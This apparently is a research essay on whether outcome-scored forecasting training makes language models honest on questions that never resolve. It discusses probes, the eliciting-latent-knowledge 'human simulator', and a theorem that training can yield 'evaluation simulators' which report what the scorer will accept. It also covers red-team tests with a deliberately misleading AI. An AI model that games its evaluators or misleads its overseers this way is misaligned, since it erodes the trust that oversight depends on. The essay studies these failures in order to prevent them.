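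These results matter because they concern deception directly, and a weak overseer could use the method on questions that will never resolve. But the researchers generated the training scores with four copies of one model and instructed only one to deceive, so the method had an honest majority to compare against. Future models trained in similar ways might share a motive to mislead or a false belief.

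Peer prediction also has trouble with private knowledge. If Alice knows something that nobody else does, reporting it won't help the expert predict Bob's answer, so she gets no reward for it. Many latent facts are like this. Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group so large and varied that Alice can never be sure she is the only one who knows, but they describe this as closer to a heuristic than a robust solution.

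### An experiment that would test honesty

Testing whether honesty carries over would require comparing a model's reports with its beliefs on questions that its training rewards don't cover. Researchers could do this with three copies of one model. They would train the first on forecasts scored against outcomes up to a month ahead. The second would get the same questions, but an AI judge would grade its answers immediately. The third, like Requiem in Arun's story, would get outcome scores for short-range forecasts and the judge's grades for long-range ones.

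After training, each copy would forecast about 1,000 events due to resolve 6 to 18 months later. An outside body would seal the forecasts so nobody could act on them, change them or use them for training. On the same day, the researchers would collect separate evidence of what each copy believed.

Researchers could ask about each event repeatedly in neutral terms, as the MASK benchmark does for facts, but the training may have shaped those answers too. They could also use short-range questions with known outcomes to train a probe, a small program that estimates a probability from the model's internal activity. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) applies probes to forecasters and finds that the forecasters' internal activations are a much more reliable signal. However, a probe may pick up information that the model contains but doesn't use, and whether that counts as a belief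 is debatable. For some questions, researchers could plant the belief by training the model on invented documents, much as Zhang and Stadie planted outcomes to study leakage. They would then know fairly well what the model ought to believe, but only about fictional events.

When the sealed questions resolved, the outcomes would help to interpret any gap between reports and beliefs:

| Reports and belief evidence | Which predicts the outcomes better | Likely explanation |
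|---|---|---|
| Agree | Both predict well | Honesty and skill both carried over |
| Agree | Neither predicts well | The model is honest but lacks skill at long range |
| Differ | The belief evidence | The model had information that it did not report |
| Differ | The reports | The measure of belief is poor |

The third row would be the most worrying, though a model might also leave out information because it can't use it. To separate these cases, the researchers could randomly split each copy's questions into two halves. They would tell the copy that the outcome will determine its score on one half, and that a reviewer will grade the other half today. If the copy's reports changed with the scoring it was told to expect, but the evidence about its beliefs did not, lack of ability would be a poor explanation for the missing information.

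About a thousand questions would be enough to detect a small gap between what a model believes and what it reports. Suppose a model correctly believes that each of many events has an 80% chance but reports 70%. This adds an average of 0.01 to its Brier penalty, but luck makes the added penalty vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.08. The average would reach twice its standard error after about 256 questions. Reaching that threshold would take about 64 questions if the model misreported by 20 points, and about 1,000 if it misreported by 5. The real numbers would be higher, because the probe would make errors and many of the outcomes would depend on the same wars, elections and recessions.

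## Whether questions that resolve can stand for questions that never do

The sealed-forecast experiment would test a model on events up to 18 months away. People also ask about the distant future, about what would have happened if someone had acted differently, and about right and wrong. A good record on scored forecasts is a reason to trust a model's answers to these questions only if the scored questions are representative of them.

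### Six kinds of question

The table starts with questions like those in a typical training set and moves away from them.

| Kind of question | Example | What could score it |
|---|---|---|
| Resolves soon | Will tomorrow's high temperature in Dallas be above 84°F? | The weather record, a day later |
| Resolves in decades | Will Americans catch half as many colds in 2040 as they do now? | Health statistics in 2040, if anyone collects them |
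| Conditional on something that does not happen | If the central bank raises interest rates in March, will unemployment pass 5% by December? (It leaves them alone.) | Nothing, once the condition fails |
| Causal | Would a Democratic victory harm the economy? | No single outcome, though randomised trials can settle some causal questions |
| About a hidden fact | Does the program that the model just wrote contain a back door? | Sometimes an inspection, or a test case where developers planted the fact |
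| Conceptual or moral | Is it wrong to break a promise to someone who has died? | No outcome, only consistency or other people's agreement |

The order is rough. Vivalt's questions about economic trials, for example, were causal, and they resolved.

A question with a date can also fail to resolve. Astral Codex Ten put the question about colds to FutureSearch's forecasting system, which gave a 7% chance. A rival system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though all three could share a mistake. According to FutureSearch's output, the US doesn't routinely count colds, so 2040 could pass without anyone being able to score the forecasts.

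Forecasters sometimes replace a conceptual question with one that resolves. Whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists depends partly on what the term means. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80%. A poll of the panel can settle this question, but forecasts are then scored against the panel's opinion. A forecaster who expects the panel to recognise AGI ten years late will score best by adding ten years to their own estimate of when it arrives. Asking whether most philosophers in 2050 will call something wrong likewise replaces a moral question with one about opinion.

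### How questions come to be scored

Trainers choose their questions rather than sampling at random from everything people ask. Turtel and colleagues define each training question as one about an event "guaranteed to resolve" by a set date. They also keep horizons short and drop unclear cases. These rules make sense for training, but they select unambiguous, short-term questions about public, reported events.

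Drawing questions from news reports can distort the sample even within ordinary subjects. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that shuts down in early 2025. In 2024, someone could reasonably have asked what its revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025, and the correct answer would have been zero. But reporters write little about a closed company, so a program that generates questions from later news will probably never produce this one. Training data built this way would include too few failures.

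Test sets are skewed as well. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, of which 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts. They concluded in 2025 that there was little evidence that skill on forecasting benchmarks generalises.

Long-range questions are the scarcest. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight questions with a forecast from five years before resolution. Rethink Priorities found very few public sources covering horizons of more than a year, let alone ten. Older predictions exist, but Open Philanthropy found many of them too imprecise to judge. For example, a 1975 prediction that a satellite system would relay data at gigabit rates by 2000 did not specify whether a single demonstration would count.

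### What a good record leaves open

Suppose 20% of the questions people put to a model resolve, and the model is honest on 95% of those. If *u* is the share of the other questions on which it is honest, its overall honesty is

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8*u* = 0.19 + 0.8*u*.

If 20% of questions resolve and a model answers 95% of those honestly, its overall honesty could be anywhere from 19% to 99%, because *u*, the share of the remaining questions it answers honestly, could be anything from 0 to 1. Scoring a million more questions that resolve would make the 95% estimate more precise, but the range would still be 80 points wide. It would narrow only if a larger share of questions resolved. If 40% did, the range would be 38% to 98%.

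The 20% is not extreme for serious long-term questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions (22%) in the institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity now have known outcomes.

Narrowing the range requires an assumption about *u*. If the model is at most 10 percentage points less honest on questions that don't resolve, overall honesty is at least 87%. If the gap could be as large as 30 points, the lower limit falls to 71%. Nobody has measured this gap for a model trained on outcomes. Even the 95% would have to come from comparing the model's reports with its beliefs, because comparing them with outcomes measures accuracy, not honesty.

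Reweighting can correct a skewed sample in some cases. Suppose 90% of a model's scored questions are about politics and 10% are about medicine, and the model is honest on 98% of the politics questions and 80% of the medical ones. Its average is 96%. If its users ask about the two subjects equally often, medicine should make up 50% of the average instead of 10%, which lowers the average to 89%.

For moral questions, the same calculation divides by zero, because the scored sample contains none. When a kind of question rarely resolves, its part of the corrected average depends on very few answers. If five-year forecasts made up 30% of a model's use, and Metaculus's eight questions had to represent them, each answer would move the overall figure by almost 4 points. Reweighting by subject also assumes that, within each subject, the questions that resolve are like those that don't. Within health,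 for example, questions about diseases that governments count may differ from questions about colds.

### Forecasts over decades

Researchers have evidence on some of the cases between questions about next month's events and questions that never resolve. Nearly all of it is about accuracy rather than honesty, and much of it comes from studies of people.

The best AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as professionals do. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the professionals' lead over the bots in Metaculus's tournament had fallen to 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.935).

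The longest-range human evidence comes from forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored these forecasts in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* and concluded that predictability tends to decline with time, but at very different rates for different subjects.

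Forecasters did surprisingly well on nuclear weapons. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, specialists scored an AUC of 0.97 and generalists 0.89 on 25-year nuclear forecasts, compared with 0.86 for 5-year forecasts of border changes. AUC is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. These results suggest that a distant question on one subject can be easier than a much nearer one on another.

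Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects where change is rare, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. The high scores are therefore a poor guide to subjects that change faster, such as technology. AUC also ignores calibration, so a forecaster who gave 4% to every event that happened and 2% to every event that didn't would earn a perfect 1.

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100. Participants' short-range records therefore gave little help in choosing between those who disagreed about the long-term risks. Accuracy could still carry over to long-range questions, because nobody yet knows which estimates were right and 38 questions give only a rough measure of a person's skill.

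### Forecasts of AI progress

Good forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved on four measures, and experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters gave only 2.3% to one of these results, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which came in July 2025. Participants were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

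Forecasters kept underestimating AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score was 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance of that happening within the year.

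Some forecasts were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports predictions from 421 people, most with some experience in AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were fairly close on most of the other benchmarks, but underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year, forecasting $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion.

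These misses aren't independent, since one unexpected acceleration could explain most of them. This matters because a forecaster can do well on average while being wrong in the same direction across a whole subject, which the average would hide. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many of the questions were about rare events or slow trends. A model trained on similar questions could learn to rely on that rule and apply it to a subject where it fails. Its forecasts would then mislead people who relied on them, even though they were honest.

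### Conditions that never come true

A proper scoring rule can reward honesty on a conditional question even if the condition later fails, provided the model answers before anyone knows. Trainers score the forecast if the central bank raises rates and drop the question if it doesn't. If the chance of a rise is *c*, the model believes unemployment would then pass 5% with probability *b*, and it reports *p*, its expected Brier penalty is

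*c*[*b*(1 − *b*) + (*p* − *b*)²].

This is lowest when *p* equals *b*, so honesty still scores best. But the incentive shrinks with *c*. Misreporting by 20 points costs an average of 0.02 when the condition has a 50% chance and 0.0004 when it has a 1% chance. Dropped questions also produce no update, so the model gets little practice with unlikely conditions. And when the question is about the past, such as how a war would have gone had a ceasefire held, the model already knows that the condition failed. Then *c* is zero and the score gives no reason to prefer one answer to another. (The argument also assumes that the forecast doesn't influence whether the condition comes true.)

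An incentive to be honest doesn't make the answers accurate. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in about late 2025 and found that the models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They seemed not to fully understand what conditional questions meant. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought that AI systems in November 2026 were still worse at such questions than the best superforecasters. The institute is working on a better measurement. Meanwhile, the forecasting companies FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen offer conditional forecasts to customers.

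### Correlation and cause

Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer the question people care about. Alexander's example is whether a Democratic victory would harm the economy. Voters may elect Democrats because the economy is already bad, and it may then stay bad.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the economy is bad before the election. The Democrats win 80% of the time if it is bad and 40% of the time if it is good. Whoever wins, the economy has a 70% chance of being bad the following year if it was bad before the election, and a 20% chance if it was good. The honest conditional forecasts of a bad economy are then 53% if the Democrats win and 33% if the Republicans do, even though the election result has no effect on the economy.

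FutureSearch warns its customers about this in *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*. It recommends a separate tool for choices that the customer controls, because the effect of a choice is a causal question. Another approach is to add conditions. In the example, the two forecasts become equal once the forecaster also specifies the state of the economy before the election. Alexander suggests that an AI could work through all 1,024 combinations of ten such yes-or-no conditions, which would be absurd to ask of people. At least one company does something similar, but no study has tested how well it works. The method can also fail if nobody thinks to include a relevant condition, and an ordinary outcome would not reveal the omission.

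### Replaying a world with one change

Researchers can use computer games to observe causal outcomes. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. A forecaster reads a report on a game at turn 60 and answers questions about later turns, such as whether one civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The computer then continues the game and scores the forecasts. For a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, and play the altered copy.

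The two changes tested were switching a civilisation's government to a republic and giving it 500 gold. When told of the change, all nine models in the main comparison moved their forecasts in the right direction on average. Compared with keeping the original forecast, the improvement was 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

Forecasts that moved in the right direction were not always good. In a small test with Claude Opus 4.5, the Brier score was 0.169 on ordinary forecasts and 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing. With the switch to a republic it was 0.360, far worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by always answering 50%. The model therefore had trouble with working out what the change would do, not with the wording of the question.

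Forecasts were also less accurate at longer ranges. The nine models' average Brier score was 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the models did at the longer ranges, so they were overconfident. Forecasts of a civilisation's wealth show this most clearly. One analysis used a figure that the model gave the treasury only a 10% chance of falling below. At 180 to 210 turns ahead, the treasury fell below that figure about half the time. Misreading the reports can't explain this, because the models made almost no errors on questions about turn 60 itself.

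Freeciv is much simpler than the real world, and its computer opponents follow fixed rules. Lee and colleagues present the causal tests as demonstrations. But Alexander argues that the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in the game and the real world, even if the game is easier overall. For forecasts 30 turns ahead, the models' rankings in Freeciv correlated at 0.63 with their rankings on real-world questions. The correlation was only 0.17 at 150 turns and 0.48 at 210, so short-range skill in the real world did not reliably predict longer-range skill in the game.

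Developers could also use such games for training. Lee and colleagues suggest replaying a saved game many times and scoring a forecast against how often the event happened, which would remove most of the luck from the score. A model would get practice on causal questions with known answers, though it might learn little that applies outside Freeciv.

### Reasons to expect honesty to extend

If developers scored a random tenth of all questions, and the model could not tell which, the scored questions would be a fair sample. In practice, some questions go unscored almost at random, such as those in *FutureWorld* whose sources published late. A model that can't foresee such a delay has no basis for answering those questions differently.

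The case for a wider extension starts with the reasoning that both kinds of question share. Predicting whether a merger will go through next month and whether an industry will consolidate over 20 years both require weighing past cases, incentives and current evidence, and the same network does both. To be honest on one and not the other, the network would have to distinguish between them, and the forecasting reward doesn't train it to do that.

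Training on many subjects strengthens this argument, because a habit that works for elections, storms and drug approvals is less likely to depend on the details of any one of them. OpenForecaster's better calibration on science exams is consistent with this. However, exams and news events both have answers that someone can check, so adding more subjects like these does not show how the model will behave on questions that nobody can check.

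Questions that take years to resolve could help test whether a model's honesty extends beyond the period it was trained on. If a model trained on one-month forecasts were equally honest at one year and at five, it would be reasonable to expect much the same at ten. Questions that resolve early can also provide some evidence about a distant outcome. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested "conditional trees", a way of generating such questions about long-term problems, in interviews with 24 people about the risks of advanced AI. But someone still has to judge how strongly each early event bears on the final outcome, and that judgement isn't scored. Neither approach extends to moral questions, which never resolve.

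### Reasons to expect it to stop

Questions that resolve often come with evidence that unresolvable questions lack, such as polls, official statistics and other forecasters' opinions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market price on 26 of the 122 questions where it could see one. There is no market price for a question such as whether a promise to the dead is binding. A model that has learned to use outside evidence well may have no settled belief without it, and could then give a confident answer that reflects neither knowledge nor belief.

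A separate problem is the lack of feedback on questions that never resolve. Outcome scores penalise a model for exaggerating about elections, but no outcome ever lowers its score for exaggerating about moral questions. Its behaviour on moral questions depends on its original training text, whatever carries over from forecasting, and any other training it receives. If that other training rewards answers people like, it may make the model more inclined to please them, and the forecasting reward can't directly correct this.

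Questions that resolve also look different from those that don't. A training question usually has a deadline, a named source and precise criteria. A user asking for moral advice supplies none of these, and phrases such as "by 2100" or "what would have happened if" are easy to recognise. If the model was trained on approval for one style of question and on outcomes for the other, the style alone could determine which habit it follows, even if it plans no deception. This is the strongest objection to the argument from shared reasoning, because training on both approval and outcomes rewards the model for telling the two kinds of question apart, while training on forecasts alone does not.

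### What researchers could test

Researchers could easily test the effect of these cues. They could take questions that do resolve, remove the deadline and criteria, and ask them casually, as a user seeking an opinion would. They could also add a deadline and an official-looking source to questions that nobody will score. If these changes altered the model's reports but not the evidence about its beliefs, the cues would be affecting its honesty. A simpler first step would be to ask the model which questions in a mixed list will eventually resolve. If it could barely tell, it would have little opportunity to treat the two kinds differently.

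Researchers must wait longer to score forecasts of more distant events, but they can check immediately whether those forecasts are coherent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) does this for share returns several years ahead, asking models to assume that each company will still be on the stock market by then. For conditional questions, researchers can collect forecasts before anyone knows whether the condition will hold, then score those where it does. They can use trials and simulated worlds to test answers to causal questions.

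For hidden facts, developers can plant a back door in a program, make sure the model knows about it, and ask the model whether the program has one. They could score the response because they would know the answer. The planted cases would still be a selected sample, because developers can plant only the kinds of secret they have thought of.

Conceptual and moral questions are the hardest, but a model's honesty about them can still be tested in principle. Honesty depends on whether the model's report matches its belief, so the test requires a reliable measure of belief but not the correct answer. Researchers could use a probe to measure belief, but they would have to train it on questions with known answers and assume that it still works on questions without them.

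## Whether the model learns to be honest or to say what will be scored as correct

A model that answers every scored question correctly could have learned to report what it believes, or to give whatever answer its scorer will mark as correct. A model that follows the second rule is an evaluation simulator. Both rules produce the same answers whenever the scorer is right, so nobody can tell from a perfect training record which one the model has learned.

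### Inflation and the official figure

Suppose trainers ask a model whether prices rose by more than 4% last year, and will score its answer against a figure that the national statistics office publishes next month. The office usually measures prices accurately, but last year the government capped the prices of basic foods. The office recorded the capped prices, while shoppers found empty shelves and paid far more at street markets. The model infers from other data that prices probably rose by about 5% and that the official figure will be about 3%.

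| | Chance that prices rose by more than 4% | Chance that the official figure is above 4% | Honest model says | Simulator says | Average Brier penalty, honest model | Average Brier penalty, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Year with price caps | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Year with no official figure | 90% | None | 90% | Unclear | None | None |

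In ordinary years both models earn the same score, so the training favours neither. In a year with price caps, it strongly favours the simulator. Trainers can avoid rewarding a false answer by asking for the official figure, because 10% is then the honest forecast. But the model would then practise forecasting only official figures, and its users may want to know what happened to prices.

### The diamond in the vault

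*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the general problem of getting a model to report what it knows about facts that the questioner can't observe. In the paper's example, an AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences whose footage looks good. Some of those sequences would swap the diamond for a fake. The predictor must in some way represent the swap to forecast the footage correctly, so it would help to be able to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there.

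The obvious approach is to add a second part, the reporter, and train it on simple scenes in which people are sure of the answer. The goal is a "direct translator", which puts the predictor's own estimate of where the diamond is into human terms. The training could instead produce a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude. Both give the same answers in simple scenes, so they have the same training loss. If the diamond is gone but the footage shows a convincing fake, and the reporter is asked whether the diamond is still there, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If people mislabel even one training scene, the simulator fits the data better because it copies the mistake.

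Christiano and colleagues considered a remedy similar to delayed verification. If trainers had another way to know what happened in scenes that would fool an observer, they could reward the translator and penalise the simulator. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to trick the people watching, and then label the scene truthfully.

That would rule out a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but one that imitates a very careful observer would still pass. Suppose a human operator could exploit any of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. A reporter that predicted what a very careful person would conclude after checking for all 100 would label every training scene correctly. It would fail only when the AI used a trick that no human understands. Scoring answers against later events has the same limit, because it penalises a model for repeating what a hurried overseer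 would believe but not for predicting what a well-informed resolver will record.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues stated the problem formally using causal influence diagrams, in which circles stand for facts about the world, squares for the model's decisions and diamonds for its reward. An arrow from one fact to another means the first influences the second. An arrow from a fact to a decision means the model can see that fact when it decides.

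Their first example is a model that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, which the developers also see. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the model may be able to infer whether the sun was shining, but no instrument recorded it. The diagram therefore has arrows from sunshine to the measurements but none to the reward. The developers can reward a correct answer about temperature, but they can't directly check an answer about sunshine.

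An answer is truthful if it is correct, and it is honest if it gives the value the model considers most likely. A model that earns a reward for every truthful answer does best by being honest. In the paper's example, an infallible video review checks a football referee's calls after the match. The referee should always make the call that seems most likely to be right, and that call is honest even if it turns out to be wrong.

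Real evaluators make mistakes, and the results depend on when they make them:

| Evaluator during training | Evaluator on other questions | What training produces |
|---|---|---|
| Makes mistakes that the model can learn to predict | Any | Every fully capable model is an evaluation simulator |
| Always right | Sometimes wrong | Possibly an honest model, possibly a simulator |
| Always right | Always right | The two give the same answers everywhere |

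"Fully capable" here means that the model gives the best answer for its reward even when conditions change. For example, if the wind gauge jams at "no wind" and the model has that information, it ignores the reading and infers the wind from the other measurements.

The first row follows almost directly from the definitions. If a model is rewarded for matching the evaluator and can tell when the evaluator will be wrong, it earns the most reward by giving the same wrong answer.

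The second row is the impossibility theorem. Its proof compares the goal of giving the true answer with the goal of matching the evaluator. During training the evaluator is always right, so the same answers are best for both goals. A model that pursues the second goal with full competence everywhere scores perfectly in training, and a training method that has no preference among perfect scorers might produce it. Outside training, on a question that the evaluator gets wrong, this model gives the evaluator's answer instead of the true one.

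Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model trained on an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would conclude. Its developers would see the difference only on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find.

### What "guarantee" leaves open

According to the theorem, feedback on a model's behaviour can't guarantee an honest model, even when the feedback is always correct. The theorem doesn't establish how often a training method will produce an honest model, which could be 999 times in 1,000 or once in 1,000.

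The theorem also applies only to training methods that are "indifferent" between fully capable models. By the paper's definition, a method is indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. A method that always produces honest models still counts as indifferent if its developers can't establish that it does. This assumption already contains most of the conclusion. If training may produce any model with a perfect score, and one such model is a simulator, then training may produce a simulator. The theorem is still useful because it shows that a solution must give a reason why training would favour the honest model over a simulator with the same score.

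The other assumptions make the setting simpler than real training. The model and the developers divide the world into the same variables, every question refers clearly to one of them, and the model is never wrong about what it observes directly. The result about predictable mistakes also requires that the model's answer affect nothing except its reward, which excludes self-fulfilling forecasts. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. The theorem assumes this difficulty is absent, so it doesn't cover moral questions unless the model and its developers mean the same thing by "wrong".

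Friedl and colleagues' model also gives a single answer, such as "the sun is shining", whereas most forecasters report probabilities. The same ambiguity arises with probabilities, because if the resolver is always right, the chance that it records "yes" equals the chance that the event happens.

Scoring rules were designed to encourage honest answers to questions that someone will score. Some auctions similarly encourage people to bid what an item is really worth to them. In one such auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidding above or below one's real valuation can't help. This works because the auctioneer actually hands over the item. Friedl and colleagues point out that developers want a model that answers honestly even when nobody will reward it for doing so.

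### What Galle's telescope would have settled

Delayed verification can make a hidden fact observable. Neptune is too faint to see with the naked eye, but astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in Uranus's orbit. On the night of 23–24 September 1846, Johann Gottfried Galle observed it through a telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree. In Friedl and colleagues' diagrams, the telescope adds an arrow from the planet to Galle's decision.

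Suppose a model had been trained in 1845 on whether an unknown planet was disturbing Uranus, by overseers who were convinced there was none. If they had graded its answer immediately, they would have rewarded "no", and a capable model would have learned to say "no" while believing "yes", as in the first row of the table above. If they had waited until Galle observed Neptune, they would have rewarded "yes". Every fully capable model is dishonest in the first case, but may be honest in the second. The gain from waiting is largest where overseers are confidently wrong in predictable ways.

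The observation would not have revealed why the model said "yes". An honest model would have said it because it believed the planet existed, while a simulator would have said it because it expected astronomers to find one. To tell them apart, the trainers would need to ask about a planet that the model knew about but astronomers would never find. They could not score that question, and marking "yes" wrong because nobody had found a planet would reward the simulator.

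The same is true of any outcome score. A model that predicts the resolver's record has, by definition, the best expected score on every question that the record settles. An honest model can match that score but can't beat it. Scoring a representative sample of questions would not change this, because the scores would still come from records. The better calibration that Chandak and colleagues found on science exams is also consistent with either honesty or predicting the record, since exams have answer keys.

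When nobody will score a question, a simulator has no verdict to predict. It might say what a resolver would have recorded, what most published sources say, or what the user seems likely to accept. The fictional model Requiem, for example, wrote impressive long-range forecasts for an immediate grader. Simulators that earn the same training score could disagree on questions that nobody will score.

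### The case for extending tested methods

The researcher Carl Shulman gives an ambitious version of the hopeful case in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He starts from the idea that people can test rules of reasoning on questions with knowable answers, then apply the rules that work to harder questions.

One example is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses before collecting data. Shulman says that only about half of the studies in leading journals may replicate, but that studies replicate about as well as they should when the journal has accepted the plan in advance and promised to publish any result. AI developers could look for similar rules that improve a model's answers on checkable questions. Shulman would keep the rules few and simple so that nobody could hide the desired answers in them. Developers would then train an AI to deceive people while following the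 rules, and strengthen the rules until it failed. They could also test the method on history, for example by giving a model only the data available in 1900 and checking whether it anticipates quantum mechanics.

Shulman's plan relies on more than good forecasting scores to make a model honest. It assumes that developers have already solved other problems in getting models to follow rules, and it uses interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to find out what the model treats as true. Shulman also warns that large historical events provide few independent tests. For example, training a model on the right answer about quantum mechanics also gives it a strong hint about nuclear weapons. Data about the love lives of 100 million people would contain far more independent cases but would teach the model little about the world economy.

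Lukas Finnveden, who credits Shulman with many of the ideas, applies them to forecasting in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). Finnveden expects that developers will have no true outcomes to train on for forecasts more than about a year ahead, so they will have to rely on human feedback. They could use forecasts of 1 to 12 months to learn what feedback to give. People should be able to understand the lessons, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work. A prompt of 100,000 words that improves forecasts for reasons nobody can explain would be a poor guide to questions decades away.

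The laboratory would also test deception by having one team make the AI's advice as subtly misleading as possible while people tried to forecast with its help. If the people forecasting accepted terrible forecasts, Finnveden would assume that a scheming AI could also mislead them about longer-range questions.

The strongest version of the hopeful case relies on methods that people can inspect, and it doesn't require honesty to spread by itself. A reviewer who can't know what will happen in 2050 can still check whether a forecast uses a sensible base rate and considers the opposite conclusion. To mislead the reviewer, a model would have to produce a forecast that passes these checks.

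But the laboratory still scores forecasts against records. Shulman's example of an unambiguous answer is the government's statistics on wheat production in Iowa. Those figures are probably close to the real harvest, but they are the same kind of evidence as the official inflation figure. A rule such as "trust the statistics office" would do well in every ordinary year and fail in the year with price caps. Shulman also suggests that if people of different political views trained models for predictive accuracy and got the same answers, bystanders would have good reason to trust those answers. Such agreement would be evidence against political bias but weaker evidence of honesty, because models that had all learned to predict the same records would also agree.

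The deception test comes closest to the problem because it includes a model known to be misleading people. If people fail the test, developers learn that their checks are inadequate. Passing shows only that people withstood one team's attempts to mislead them, and a more capable model might find a better method.

Finnveden does not expect forecasting to replace work on eliciting latent knowledge. A model trained to predict share prices could develop powerful methods and interesting theories about the world, but its developers would see only the prices.

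### Is honesty the simpler rule?

Training may tend to produce simple rules before complicated ones. If so, and if honesty is simpler than simulation, training would be more likely to lead to honesty, and the theorem would no longer apply.

There is a good argument that honesty is simpler for forecasters than predicting what will be scored as correct. To predict the official inflation figure, a model normally has to estimate how much prices rose and then how the statistics office will measure the rise. An honest model only needs the first estimate. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues note that a human simulator needs a complete account of how people reason, while a direct translator only needs to locate each human concept in the predictor.

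They also describe how this advantage could disappear. The simulator's complexity depends on how people think, so it stays the same as the predictor grows, while the translator's task can become harder. Suppose simulating a person always takes 100 arbitrary units of complexity. Translation might take 10 units if the predictor uses familiar concepts, but 1,000 if the question is how many people are in a room and the predictor represents the room as a collection of atoms. A preference for simplicity would favour honesty in the first case and simulation in the second.

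Favouring the rule that needs less computation has a similar problem, because predicting what people will believe sometimes takes less computation than working out what is true. Christiano and colleagues imagine a robber who hacks the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and decides later whether to steal it. Once the camera is hacked, the model can predict what observers will believe, even though the robber hasn't yet decided whether to take the diamond. Similarly, if a government ordered its statistics office to publish an inflation figure of 3%, a model could predict the published figure without estimating prices.

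A language model's training text may also make the record easier to learn, because official figures appear in thousands of articles and street-market prices in very few. Whether honesty is simpler therefore depends on the model and the subject, and developers would need evidence about both before relying on honesty being simpler.

### Would many different resolvers make simulation too costly?

Trainers could also settle questions using hundreds of unrelated sources, such as courts, weather stations and company accounts. A model that predicts what will be scored as correct would have to learn each source's peculiarities, while an honest model would only need to estimate the truth.

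This should help against copied mistakes. Suppose there are 100 resolvers, each of which settles 1% of the questions and makes a predictable mistake on 2% of its own. Suppose also that an honest answer to a wrongly resolved question adds 0.64 to the Brier penalty, as in the year with price caps. By learning one resolver's mistakes, the model would improve its average penalty by only

0.64 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.000128.

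If all the resolvers made the same mistake, learning it once would be worth 0.0128, a hundred times as much as learning one of 100 separate mistakes. If the mistakes were separate, the model would have to learn all 100 patterns to gain the full 0.0128. Training might never get that far, although a more capable model would have a better chance.

When the resolvers are right, varying them does much less to discourage a model from learning to say what the resolver will record. The model can follow that rule without knowing any resolver's faults, and the rule is no harder to follow with 100 resolvers than with one. Resolvers are also often less varied than they seem. Turtel and colleagues, for example, used one language model, reading news reports, to resolve every training question, so a mistake shared by the press would affect many subjects at once.

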